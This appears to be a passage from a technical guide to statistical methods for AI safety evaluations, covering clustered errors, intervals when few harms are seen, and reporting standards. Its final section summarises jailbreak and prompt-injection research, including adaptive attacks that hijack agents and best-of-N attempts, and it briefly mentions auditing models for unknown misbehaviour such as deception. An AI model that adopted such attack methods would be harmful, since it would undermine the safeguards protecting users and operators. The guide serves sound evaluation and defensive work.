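Within a category, the design effect is $1 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.9$, so each category estimate has a variance of $0.0009 \times 1.9 = 0.00171$. With each category weighted 1/9, the nine variances add $9 \times 0.00171/81 = 0.00019$ to the variance of the overall estimate. The covariance between any two category estimates is $0.1 \times 0.09/10 = 0.0009$, so the 36 pairs add $2 \times 36 \times 0.0009/81 = 0.0008$, about four times as much as the variances.

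| Calculation | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|
| All labels independent | 1.0 points |
| Templates allowed for within categories only | 1.4 points |
| Covariances between categories included | 3.1 points |

The 900 prompts give about as much precision as 91 independent ones. With ten different templates in each category, or 90 in all, the standard error really would be 1.4 points. However, sharing templates makes comparisons between categories more precise, because a strong template raises the rates in both categories and its effect partly cancels in the difference. The standard error of the difference between two categories is 4.0 points with shared templates and 5.8 with separate ones. *Who Gets Named* similarly notes that grouping prompts makes comparisons between models more precise when every model answers the same prompts.

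Benchmarks often share templates for this reason. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) applied a common set of jailbreak attacks to 264 seed requests, 24 from each of 11 hazard categories. They report results for eleven attacks, which raised the average unsafe rate from 11.1% to 18.7%. This design works well for measuring how much these attacks raise the unsafe rate on these seeds. But as an estimate for jailbreaks in general, the 18.7% is based on a sample of eleven attacks, and adding more seeds would not make that sample larger.

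Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a general formula for designs that combine every item with every wording of the instructions. For $N$ items and $V$ wordings, a simplified version is

$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{wording}}^2}{V}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{both}}^2}{NV},$$

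where the last term covers effects specific to one pairing of item and wording, along with random noise. More items do not reduce the middle term. In Messing's simulations, ordinary 95% intervals therefore contained the true value less often as the number of items grew.

The judge can also be a shared source of error. Messing broke down the variance for 141 responses from a safety benchmark and found that the choice of judge model accounted for 43.8% of it. The wording of the judge's instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings is projected to cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Correcting the judge with human labels, as in the previous section, deals with this error more directly.

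### More prompts or more outputs per prompt

Evaluators who can afford more labels can test more prompts or collect more outputs for each one. Let $Q_i$ be the probability that prompt $i$ draws a harmful output. Write $B$ for the variance of $Q_i$ between prompts, and $A$ for the average of $Q_i(1-Q_i)$, the variance between outputs of one prompt. The two add up to $p(1-p)$. With $n$ prompts and $k$ outputs each,

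$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{B}{n}+\frac{A}{nk}.$$

*Beyond the Singular* (2025) derives this formula for benchmarks in general. Repeated outputs from the same prompt reduce only the second term, while new prompts reduce both. If new prompts cost nothing, one output per prompt always gives the most precise estimate for a fixed number of labels $nk$.

Suppose the harm rate is 10% and $B$ makes up 60% of the variance. The table compares ways to spend the labels:

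| Prompts × outputs | Labels | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 180 × 5 | 900 | 1.8 points |
| 900 × 1 | 900 | 1.0 points |
| 900 × 5 | 4,500 | 0.8 points |
| 4,500 × 1 | 4,500 | 0.4 points |

Repeats become worthwhile when prompts are expensive. If a new prompt costs $c_P$ to write and check, and each output costs $c_O$ to generate and label, then $n$ prompts cost $n(c_P + kc_O)$. For a fixed budget, the variance is proportional to

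$$\left(B+\frac{A}{k}\right)(c_P+kc_O) = Bc_P + Ac_O + kBc_O + \frac{Ac_P}{k}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $k$ to zero gives

$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{A}{B}\cdot\frac{c_P}{c_O}}.$$

In the example, $A/B$ is two thirds. If a prompt costs as much as a labelled output, the best number of outputs per prompt is one. If a prompt costs 20 times as much because an expert needs a long time to write it, the best number is about four.

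Repeats are also the only option once the evaluator has used every prompt on a fixed list. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives a version of the formula for a fixed list. In the notation here, sampling $n$ prompts from a list of $N$ multiplies the between-prompt term by about $1-n/N$. When $n = N$, that term is zero and only the randomness of the outputs remains.

Messing tested the trade-off on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. With the same number of model calls, asking every question three times gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using the calls for new questions first. Once the 200 available questions had been used, varying the wording of the instructions was better than stopping.

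Having an automatic judge rate the same response again adds even less information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), repeated ratings on one benchmark had correlations of 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent to 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

Miller advises against setting the model's temperature to zero (greedy decoding) to avoid the need for repeats. Suppose the values of $Q_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each answer is a single yes or no. At temperature zero, every probability above one half becomes 1 and every probability below it becomes 0. This removes the variance between outputs for the same prompt but triples the variance between prompts, from 1/12 to 1/4. Greedy decoding can also change the rate itself.

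### What repeated outputs reveal

Repeats are much more useful for finding out which prompts can fail. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran all 5,694 prompts in the AIR-Bench safety benchmark on two small models. They first took five outputs per prompt, then 150 in a separate test.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
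| Unsafe outputs, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe outputs, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with no failure in 5 outputs | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of those, prompts that failed in the 150-output run | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

Generating thirty times as many outputs barely changed the harm rate, but it showed that many apparently safe prompts could produce harmful outputs. This is expected, because a prompt with a 1% chance of a harmful output has a 95% chance of producing five safe outputs in a row, but a 78% chance of producing at least one harmful output in 150.

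Some of the 790 failures are probably mistakes by the judge. When one of the researchers checked 200 responses, 19% of those the judge had called failures were not failures, and the judge can make a mistake on any of the 150 outputs. The stable harm rate also doesn't show that the estimate is precise for requests outside the benchmark. AIR-Bench's prompts fall into 314 groups, each with about 18 prompts that share the same intent, and Broadwater and Broadwater acknowledge that their own intervals don't account for this grouping. If the correlation within groups were 0.3, the 5,694 prompts would give roughly as much information as 930 independent ones.

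In an earlier study, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) compared shallow and deep testing of four models on 90 AIR-Bench prompts, taking 3 outputs per prompt and then 100, both at temperature zero. For every model, the share of prompts without a failure was lower with 100 outputs. The estimated failure rates stabilized after about 20 to 50 outputs per prompt, but only at the rate for those 90 prompts. If $B$ again made up 60% of the variance, 9,000 outputs from 90 prompts would be worth at most 150 independent ones. Broadwater allows for this by resampling prompts instead of outputs to compute intervals for the overall rates.

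How much repeats help also depends on the category. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) ran 876 harmful prompts on four models with 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts changed label at least once between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. Of 112 requests for copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 outputs got the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. An evaluator who wants to know which prompts can fail should therefore use more repeats for copyright than for self-harm.

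Reports need to make clear whether they count prompts or outputs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which describes a test of 328 prompts with five outputs each. Four of the prompts had a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The card doesn't give the number of harmful outputs among the 1,640, so readers can't work out the harm rate per output.

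### Designing and analysing the sample

The best protection is to sample seeds first, then variants. An evaluator with 900 labels and 2,000 seeds should usually draw 900 seeds and one variant of each. If the target is the full list of variants, a seed with 30 variants must count for more than a seed with 3. The evaluator can draw seeds with probability proportional to their number of variants, or draw them with equal probability and weight each label by its seed's number of variants. Two or three variants per seed are enough to estimate $\rho$ for planning the next evaluation.

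If the prompts already come in groups, the evaluator can calculate a clustered standard error. For a simple average, Miller's formula is equivalent to

$$\operatorname{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_g\left[\sum_{i\in g}(h_i-\hat p)\right]^2.$$

The inner sum is the number of harmful responses in a group minus the number expected at the average rate. Suppose that 9 of the 90 seeds get harmful responses to all ten paraphrases and the other 81 get none. The inner sum is then 9 for each harmful seed and −1 for each harmless one. The standard error is $\sqrt{(9 \times 81 + 81 \times 1)/900^2}$, or 3.2 points, compared with 1 point from the ordinary formula.

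A stratified estimate needs the category weights as well:

$$\operatorname{SE}^2 = \sum_g\left[\sum_k\frac{W_k}{n_k}\sum_{i\in g,k}(h_i-\hat p_k)\right]^2.$$

Here a group includes all prompts that share a template, whatever their category. Adding a group's terms across categories before squaring includes the covariances between categories, which calculating each category separately leaves out. If prompts share both seeds and templates, the evaluator can calculate the variance once with prompts grouped by seed and once with prompts grouped by template, add the two results, and subtract the ordinary variance that both include.

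These formulas need a fair number of groups. With ten templates, the standard error depends on only ten numbers, so it is unreliable and tends to be too small. Adding templates helps more than adding requests to the existing ones. Miller also suggests reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions, so readers can see when there are too few groups.

An alternative is the bootstrap, which resamples whole groups many times and measures how much the estimate varies. *Who Gets Named* did this with 10,000 resamples of whole prompts. In a stratified evaluation, the evaluator resamples seeds separately within each category. If categories share templates, however, the evaluator should draw one set of templates for each resample and apply it to all categories. Resampling templates separately within each category would break the link between categories and give the 1.4 points from the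 earlier example instead of 3.1. Evaluators can use *evalci* to compute clustered standard errors for repeated outputs.

Removing near-duplicates before sampling reduces the problem with little effort. Larsen combined two benchmarks and dropped any prompt whose text was at least 90% similar to an earlier one. This comparison catches small edits but misses paraphrases, and it may miss prompts that put different requests in the same short template. Comparing meanings would catch more paraphrases.

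In a sample of real traffic, duplicates show how often people send a request. If a popular jailbreak makes up 5% of requests, keeping only one copy would almost remove its effect on the estimated harm rate. The evaluator can instead test a few copies and give them a combined weight of 5%.

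## Reporting intervals when few or no harms are observed

When reviewers find no harmful responses, the estimated variance is zero, so the usual interval has zero width whether the sample had ten prompts or ten thousand. Clustered standard errors are also zero. A bootstrap interval has zero width too, because resampling harmless responses gives only harmless responses.

If a model's true harm rate is 1%, about 37% of samples of 100 prompts contain no harmful response. For each of those samples, the usual 95% interval excludes the true rate, so overall it contains the true rate only about 63% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports a smaller shortfall in simulated tests whose true scores were spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true score 92.5% of the time.

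### Exact, Wilson and Jeffreys intervals

Three common alternatives give sensible limits for a clean sample.

The exact interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, allows at most a 2.5% chance of error on each side. It contains every harm rate $p$ that gives at least a 2.5% chance of a count as low as the observed one or lower, and at least a 2.5% chance of a count as high or higher. With no harmful responses in $n$ prompts, the upper limit is the $p$ that solves $(1-p)^n = 0.025$.

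The Wilson interval differs from the usual one only in calculating the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed rate. It includes every candidate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate. When none of the $n$ responses is harmful, the upper limit is $1.96^2/(n+1.96^2)$.

The Jeffreys interval is a Bayesian interval that starts from a beta distribution with both parameters equal to ½, as does the smoothing in OpenAI's deployment simulation. After $x$ harmful responses in $n$ prompts, the distribution has parameters $x+\tfrac12$ and $n-x+\tfrac12$, and the interval is its middle 95%.

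| Method | 0 harmful in 100 | 1 harmful in 100 | 10 harmful in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0% to 0% | −1.0% to 3.0% | 4.1% to 15.9% |
| Exact | 0% to 3.6% | 0.03% to 5.4% | 4.9% to 17.6% |
| Wilson | 0% to 3.7% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| Jeffreys | 0% to 2.5% | 0.1% to 4.6% | 5.3% to 17.0% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals because exact intervals are usually wider than necessary. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) also favours Wilson intervals for a single yes-or-no rate, based on simulations with 15 to 100 items, and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for samples that small.

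For a safety claim, the upper limit matters more than the average width, and the Jeffreys interval has the riskiest upper limit of the three. A model with a true harm rate of 2.5% has an 8% chance of giving no harmful responses to 100 prompts, and the Jeffreys limit would then be just below the true rate. The exact method keeps the chance of an upper limit below the true rate to 2.5% or less, whatever the true rate is. Wilson's limit is almost the same as the exact one when there are no harmful responses, so either method is reasonable in that case.

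### The rule of three

After a clean result, an evaluator usually wants only an upper limit and can put the whole 5% chance of error on that side. The limit is the harm rate at which a clean sample would have a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = -2.996$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

When no harms are observed in n prompts, the rule of three approximates the one-sided 95% upper limit on the harm rate as 3/n. For 100 prompts it gives 3%, and the exact limit is 2.95%. The two-sided 95% interval in the table has a higher upper limit, 3.6%, because it allows a 2.5% chance of error on that side instead of 5%. Reports should therefore say whether a limit is one-sided.

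*Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the seminal discussion of zero counts. In 1983 they warned that observing no events does not mean there is no risk.

The rule assumes independent prompts. Paraphrases and shared templates raise the upper limit by an amount that depends on the intraclass correlation. The evaluator can't estimate this correlation from a sample with no observed harms, because all the labels are the same, and has to take it from an earlier model or assume a value.

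### Clean results in a stratified sample

Suppose the evaluator tests nine equally weighted categories with 100 prompts each and finds no harm. The upper limit on each category's harm rate is about 3%. Averaging the nine limits gives an upper limit of about 3% for the overall rate, which is far too cautious. If every category had a 3% rate, the chance of 900 harmless responses would be about 1 in a trillion.

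The right calculation asks how high the overall rate could be while a completely clean sample still had a 5% chance. The probability of no harmful responses in any category is at most

$$\prod_k (1-p_k)^{n_k} \le e^{-\sum_k n_kp_k},$$

so the expected number of harmful responses, $\sum_k n_kp_k$, can be at most about 3. The worst case puts all three where they add most to the overall rate $\sum_k W_kp_k$. One expected harmful response in category $k$ adds $W_k/n_k$, so the upper limit is

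$$R \le 3\,\max_k\frac{W_k}{n_k}.$$

For the nine equal categories, every ratio is 1/900 and the limit is 0.33%, the same as for 900 prompts drawn at random. If one category carries half the weight but still gets only 100 of the 900 prompts, its ratio is $0.5/100$ and the limit rises to 1.5%, the same as for only 200 random prompts. A 3% harm rate in that category would add 1.5 points to the overall rate, yet there would be about a 5% chance that none of its 100 prompts produced a harmful response.

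| Design, with no harmful responses | Upper 95% limit for the overall rate |
|---|---|
| Nine equal categories, 100 prompts each | 0.33% |
| One category with half the weight, given half the 900 prompts | 0.33% |
| Nine equal categories, the smallest sample being 30 prompts | 1.1% |
| One category with half the weight, given 100 of the 900 prompts | 1.5% |
| A category with 5% of the weight, given no prompts | at least 5% |

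Proportional allocation gives the lowest limit for a given number of labels because it makes all the ratios equal. Neyman allocation gives a higher limit because, when no harms are observed, the most undetected harm could be in the categories to which it gives few labels.

Oversampling risky prompts has the same drawback. In the earlier design with 10,000 labels, a classifier flagged 1% of traffic, and 7,691 labels went to the other 99%. If all 10,000 responses were harmless, the upper limit would be 0.039%, compared with 0.030% for a random sample. Assigning 90% of the labels to flagged prompts would raise the limit to 0.30%.

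An evaluator who assumes the classifier catches at least 90% of the harm can report a limit of only 0.0014% for the first design. Nearly all of the improvement comes from that assumption, which can't be tested with a sample with no observed harms.

### When some categories have a few harmful responses

The usual stratified interval can be badly wrong even when the total count isn't zero. In the design with 100 prompts per category, where one category has half the weight and the other eight have 6.25% each, reviewers might find one harmful response in each of two small categories and none in the large one. The estimated overall rate would be 0.125%, with a usual one-sided upper limit of 0.27%. This limit is much lower than the 1.5% limit for a sample with no harmful responses because the usual formula assigns no uncertainty to the large category.

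A gamma interval corrects this. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Intervals for Rate Estimation with Importance Sampling in Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation*, describe the method, which Fay and Feuer introduced in 1997. Write $w_k = W_k/n_k$ for the amount that one harmful response in category $k$ adds to the estimate, and $x_k$ for the number observed. The upper limit is the 95th percentile of a gamma distribution with

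$$\text{mean } w_{\max}+\sum_k w_kx_k \quad\text{and}\quad \text{variance } w_{\max}^2+\sum_k w_k^2x_k.$$

The calculation adds one imaginary harmful response in the category where it would count most. In the example, the upper limit is 1.6%. With no observed harm, the formula reduces to the rule-of-three limit multiplied by the largest ratio.

Chen and colleagues at Waymo use risk scores to select simulated driving events for human review. In their simulations, bootstrap intervals almost always missed the true rate when observed events were very sparse.

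They also found that the standard gamma intervals can be inconsistent when a report gives rates for both individual categories and their total. In one example, category A has 100 events with weight 1, and the lower limit for its rate is 84 per million miles. Adding category B, which has one event with weight 100, doubles the estimated rate, but the lower limit for the total falls to 68. Their weighted gamma method draws a separate gamma variable for each category and takes the weighted sum, which raises the lower limit for the total to 103.

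When each prompt has its own selection probability, the largest possible weight can be so large that the upper limit is too high to be useful. Chen and colleagues replace it with a smaller weight, estimated from an assumed relationship between selection probability and risk. The limit then depends partly on how well the risk scores predict harm.

### How strongly a clean result favours a lower rate

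Developers often want to show that a new model is safer than the last one. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur calculates how strongly a test with no observed harms supports that claim. Suppose the old harm rate was 1% and the new model may have halved it. The probability of observing no harms in $n$ prompts is $0.99^n$ if the rate is unchanged and $0.995^n$ if it halved. The ratio of the second probability to the first measures the strength of the evidence for the lower rate, and it reaches 10 at 458 prompts.

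In general, for an old rate $p$ and a new rate $rp$, evidence of strength $E$ requires about

$$n \approx \frac{\ln E}{p(1-r)}$$

clean prompts. Here are Kaur's figures for a halved rate:

| Strength of evidence | Old rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 10 to 1 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 100 to 1 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

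If the old harm rate was 0.1%, a run of 520 prompts (the size of AdvBench, a popular benchmark) with no harms is only 1.3 times as likely at half that rate as at the old rate. An evaluator who started at even odds would end up 56% confident that the rate had halved. A model with the unchanged rate would produce no harms 59% of the time.

How strong the evidence must be depends on how harmful a wrong decision would be. If releasing an unsafe model would do 100 times as much harm as delaying a safe one, an evaluator who starts at even odds needs evidence that is at least 100 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe.

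These sample sizes apply to each category separately. If 100 prompts in one category produce no harms, the result favours a harm rate that has halved from 1% to 0.5% over one that is still 1%, but by less than 2 to 1. Nine such results together give a ratio of about 93 to 1, but only for comparing a halved rate in all nine categories with an unchanged rate in all nine.

Kaur also compares a clean run with a run that has one harmful response. At an old rate of 1% and with 520 prompts, the clean run provides 1.4 times as much evidence, measured in bits, that the rate has halved. The run with one harmful response still favours the halved rate, by nearly 7 to 1, because about five harmful responses would be expected at the old rate. At an old rate of 0.1%, one harmful response favours the higher rate, but only by about 1.5 to 1.

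An evaluation that finds no harmful responses can put an upper limit on a new model's harm rate without showing whether it is better than the old model. If 520 prompts produce no harmful responses, the upper limit is 0.57%, whatever the old model's rate was. Comparing two models directly takes more data because both rates are uncertain. Kaur estimates that detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

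### OpenAI's threshold for unknown misbehaviour

The rule of three assumes that reviewers recognise every harm they see. Recognising harm is harder when nobody has yet described that kind of misbehaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* addresses this by preregistering a rate above which an audit should find any new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic.

The researchers assumed that their audit would find any new type that appeared at least 10 times in the sample, and that there were at most 10 such types. They allowed a 5% chance of missing one or more types above the threshold, which they divided equally among the 10. The threshold $\theta$ is therefore the rate at which

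$$\Pr[\text{fewer than 10 occurrences in } N \text{ turns}] = \frac{0.05}{10} = 0.005.$$

An event expected 20 times in a sample has about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. With about 700,000 sampled turns, the threshold is therefore a rate of $20/700{,}000$, or roughly 0.003%. The audit of GPT-5.4's production traffic found no new type of misbehaviour.

Allowing for 10 types raises the threshold only slightly, from 0.0022% for a single type to 0.0029%. Requiring 10 occurrences has a larger effect, because the threshold would be 0.0008% if auditors noticed every occurrence.

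The conclusion depends heavily on the audit finding every type that appears at least 10 times. The evidence for this is a retrospective test in which the audit found calculator hacking, which the researchers acknowledge was one fairly common behaviour. If the audit recognised only half of all occurrences and needed to recognise 10, the threshold would double. Deliberate deception could be harder to recognise than a misused browser tool, so the same threshold may not hold for both. Some known harms are also rarer than the threshold. GPT-5.2 produced extremist content 0.8 times per 100,000 turns, and an audit could easily miss a new behaviour that rare.

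### Looking at many categories at once

If an evaluator reports nine independent 95% intervals, the chance that at least one misses its true rate can be as high as 37%. The Bonferroni correction divides each interval's 5% error rate by nine. For a category with no harms observed in 100 prompts, this raises the one-sided upper limit from 2.95% to 5.1%. Lowering it back to 2.95% would take about 173 prompts per category. Arawjo recommends the closely related Šidák correction, which gives a limit of 5.0% here.

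Whether a correction is necessary depends on the claim. No correction is needed if the evaluator decides in advance to claim that every category's harm rate is below 3% only if all nine categories are clean. If any category's true rate is 3% or higher, that category has less than a 5% chance of being clean, so the evaluator has less than a 5% chance of making the false claim.

The problem arises when the evaluator selects the categories with no observed harms after seeing the results. If all nine true rates were 3%, there would be a 36% chance that at least one category showed no harms. A report that highlighted that category as "below 3%" would be wrong.

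The number of pairwise comparisons grows faster than the number of categories, and nine categories already form 36 pairs. If all the true rates were equal and each test had a 5% false positive rate, the evaluator would expect to find about two differences that don't exist. For testing many pairs, Arawjo recommends step-down methods, which apply the strictest threshold to the strongest result and relax it step by step for the others. These methods detect more real differences than the Bonferroni correction at the same overall error rate.

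### Sharing information between categories

Small categories have wide intervals, so it is tempting to use results from the others. A hierarchical model does this by treating the category rates as draws from a common distribution. *PEBS* (2026), a study of reward models, gives the standard formula for such partial pooling. In the notation here, the pooled estimate for category $k$ is

$$\omega_k\hat p_k+(1-\omega_k)\bar p,\qquad \omega_k=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_k},$$

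where $\bar p$ is the average across categories, $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true rates between categories, and $V_k$ is the sampling variance within the category. A small sample has a large $V_k$, so its estimate moves further towards the average.

When harm is rare, the evaluator can't use the observed variance, because a category with no observed harms would have $V_k=0$ and get no pooling. A beta-binomial model avoids this by using a beta distribution for the category rates. Suppose earlier evaluations suggest a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 99, which has a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point, and a new category has only 20 prompts.

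| Result in 20 prompts | Category alone | With the hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful responses, upper 95% limit | 13.9% | 2.5% |
| Three harmful responses, estimate | 15% | 3.3% |
| Three harmful responses, 95% interval | 3.2% to 37.9% | 0.9% to 7.2% |

For the category with no observed harms, using the model has about the same effect as adding 100 prompts that produce no harm. But if the category's true harm rate is much higher than the others', the model greatly underestimates it. The estimate falls from 15% to 3.3% because the category's own data get only a sixth of the weight.

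Partial pooling can also change verdicts. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested for an effect in nine subsets of its data. Analysed separately, six supported the conclusion that there was no meaningful effect, and three were undecided. After partial pooling, all nine supported it. If the subsets are alike, the added precision is legitimate. But in a safety evaluation, pooling can hide an undecided category that may be the one that most needs more prompts.

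Under the assumed distribution, only about 0.4% of categories should have three or more harmful responses in 20 prompts, so this category probably doesn't belong with the rest. *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) describes two models from clinical research that limit pooling when groups differ. One pools less as the differences increase, and the other first clusters similar groups and pools only within each cluster. Nine categories provide little data for estimating how much the groups differ, so evaluators should always show the unpooled counts next to the pooled estimates.

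### What developers publish

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026, gives scores by category for its Challenging Prompts evaluation, but the accompanying text doesn't state how many conversations each category contains or give weights for combining the categories. The card reports 95% intervals for its fixed set of jailbreaks. A note added six days after publication says that, in the alignment tests, "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

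Omitting the counts matters most when scores are close to perfect. According to the card, Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts to override higher-priority instructions. If that score came from one failure in 10,000 independent attempts, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate would be almost 0.05%. If it came from 100 failures in a million, the limit would be about 0.012%.

OpenAI's deployment simulation study is easier to check, because it reports rates per 100,000 turns and approximate sizes for its uniform samples. Academic papers can easily report the necessary figures too. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which presents a defence against multi-turn attacks, lists the number of dialogues in each of its five safety tests (500 to 1,400). It gives a Wilson interval for each rate and a clustered bootstrap interval for the average.

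Kaur's preliminary review of nine developer documents from 2023 to 2025 found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. None of the documents described how the prompts were related.

According to ExecutiveGov, a NIST draft recommends reporting benchmark results with confidence intervals or standard errors and qualifying claims appropriately. But a best-practice document on automated evaluations from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover refusal testing or the interpretation of results.

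### What a reader needs to recompute the estimate

The essential figures to report are each category's weight, number of prompts and number of harmful responses. If each prompt gets one independent response and humans label the responses, readers can use these figures to calculate the stratified estimate and any of the intervals above. Percentages alone are not enough, because a rate of 0.0% could mean no harmful responses in 50 prompts, with an upper limit of 5.8%, or two in 5,000, with an upper limit of 0.13%.

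A complete report should include:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Target and frame | The requests the rate is meant to describe, the list or traffic sampled, and its dates |
| System tested | Model version, system prompt, tools and sampling settings |
| Scoring | The rule for harm, and whether humans or a judge applied it |
| Category weights | Each weight, its source and the rule for assigning prompts |
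| Sampling | The number of prompts drawn from each category, how they were chosen, and any unequal selection probabilities |
| Results | Whole-number counts of harmful responses in each category, including zeros |
| Related prompts | Responses per prompt, the number of seeds and templates, and whether categories share them |
| Judge correction | Counts of each combination of human and judge labels by category, and the judge's totals for all responses |
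| Interval | Method, confidence level, one-sided or two-sided, and any correction for multiple comparisons |
| Gaps | Categories with weight but no labels, and the rate assumed for them |

Kaur points out that laboratories already have the data for such a report when they run an evaluation. For designs with shared templates or unequal selection probabilities, the simplest solution is to publish a file with one row per label. Each row can give the category, the selection probability, the verdict, and ID numbers for the prompt, seed and template. Readers can then recalculate the clustered interval without seeing any dangerous prompts or responses.

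## Why adaptive attackers break the estimate, and what can be measured instead

The estimates and intervals so far assume that prompts come from a fixed distribution. An attacker chooses what to ask for, rewords it after a refusal, tries again, and stops after getting a harmful response. Each of these actions violates an assumption behind the stratified estimate, and collecting more labels does not make any of those assumptions hold.

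### The attacker chooses the category

The evaluator takes the category weights from past use, but an attacker who will accept any kind of harmful response can send prompts only from the category with the highest rate. In the nine-category example, this raises the expected rate from the average of 6.4% to 21%, the rate for harassment. It can't go higher with prompts like those in the sampling frame, because a weighted average never exceeds the largest rate being averaged.

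Many attackers care about the topic. Someone who wants help with a violent crime gains nothing from an insulting message. But they can choose the method. In C-SafeQA, the rewriting technique mattered far more than the topic, and an attacker with a fixed topic could raise the average unsafe rate from about 21% to about 91% by picking the right technique.

Attackers can also choose where to attack. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. In a coding setting, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. The equal-weight average of the two rates is 8.9%, which is not close to the rate in either setting.

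### Wordings outside the frame

Attackers also write prompts that are not in the sampling frame, and reweighting can't correct for these.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, describes tests of agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The strongest attack in an existing test suite succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers then developed new attacks for this model, using a random subset of the tasks. On the held-out tasks, the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated environments. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found the same pattern across 12 published defences. For most of them, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero, but attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the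 12.

A clean benchmark run therefore puts an upper bound on the harm rate only for prompts like those in the benchmark. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compares two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and finds that benchmark prompts resemble one another more than three times as closely as they resemble the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how close the benchmarks are to real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle the question.

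Some evaluators replay attacks that worked in the past. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The researchers then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model.

How well a stored attack worked depended heavily on which model it had originally broken. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. The models also ranked differently against stored attacks than they had in the competition. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest success rate in the competition, at 8.5%, but the stored attacks worked less often on it (45%) than on Qwen3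 VL (53%) or Nova 1 Premier (51%).

If most of the attacks in a stored collection come from weak models, a stronger model will look almost invulnerable, even if someone attacking it directly could break it.

### Success over many attempts

A harm rate describes one response, but an attacker may need only one harmful response out of many. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. With a 1% rate and 100 attempts, that chance is 63%.

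The same 1% rate could come from a model that always responds harmfully to 1% of prompts and never to the rest. An attacker who picks a prompt at random and repeats it 100 times has only a 1% chance of succeeding. If they try a new random prompt each time, the chance returns to 63%. If they already know which prompts work, they succeed on the first attempt. The harm rate is 1% in all of these cases, so it isn't enough to tell them apart.

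To cover models between these extremes, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, let the chance of success per attempt vary between requests according to a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The expected share of requests that an attacker breaks within $n$ attempts is then

$$S(n) = 1-\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+n)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

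where $B$ is the beta function. The next table compares three models with the same 1% harm rate, assuming that the attacker sticks to one request. The middle column uses $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=9.9$.

| Attempts per request | Every request has a 1% chance | Chances vary between requests | 1% of requests always succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% | 1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 21.7% | 1% |
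| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 37.3% | 1% |

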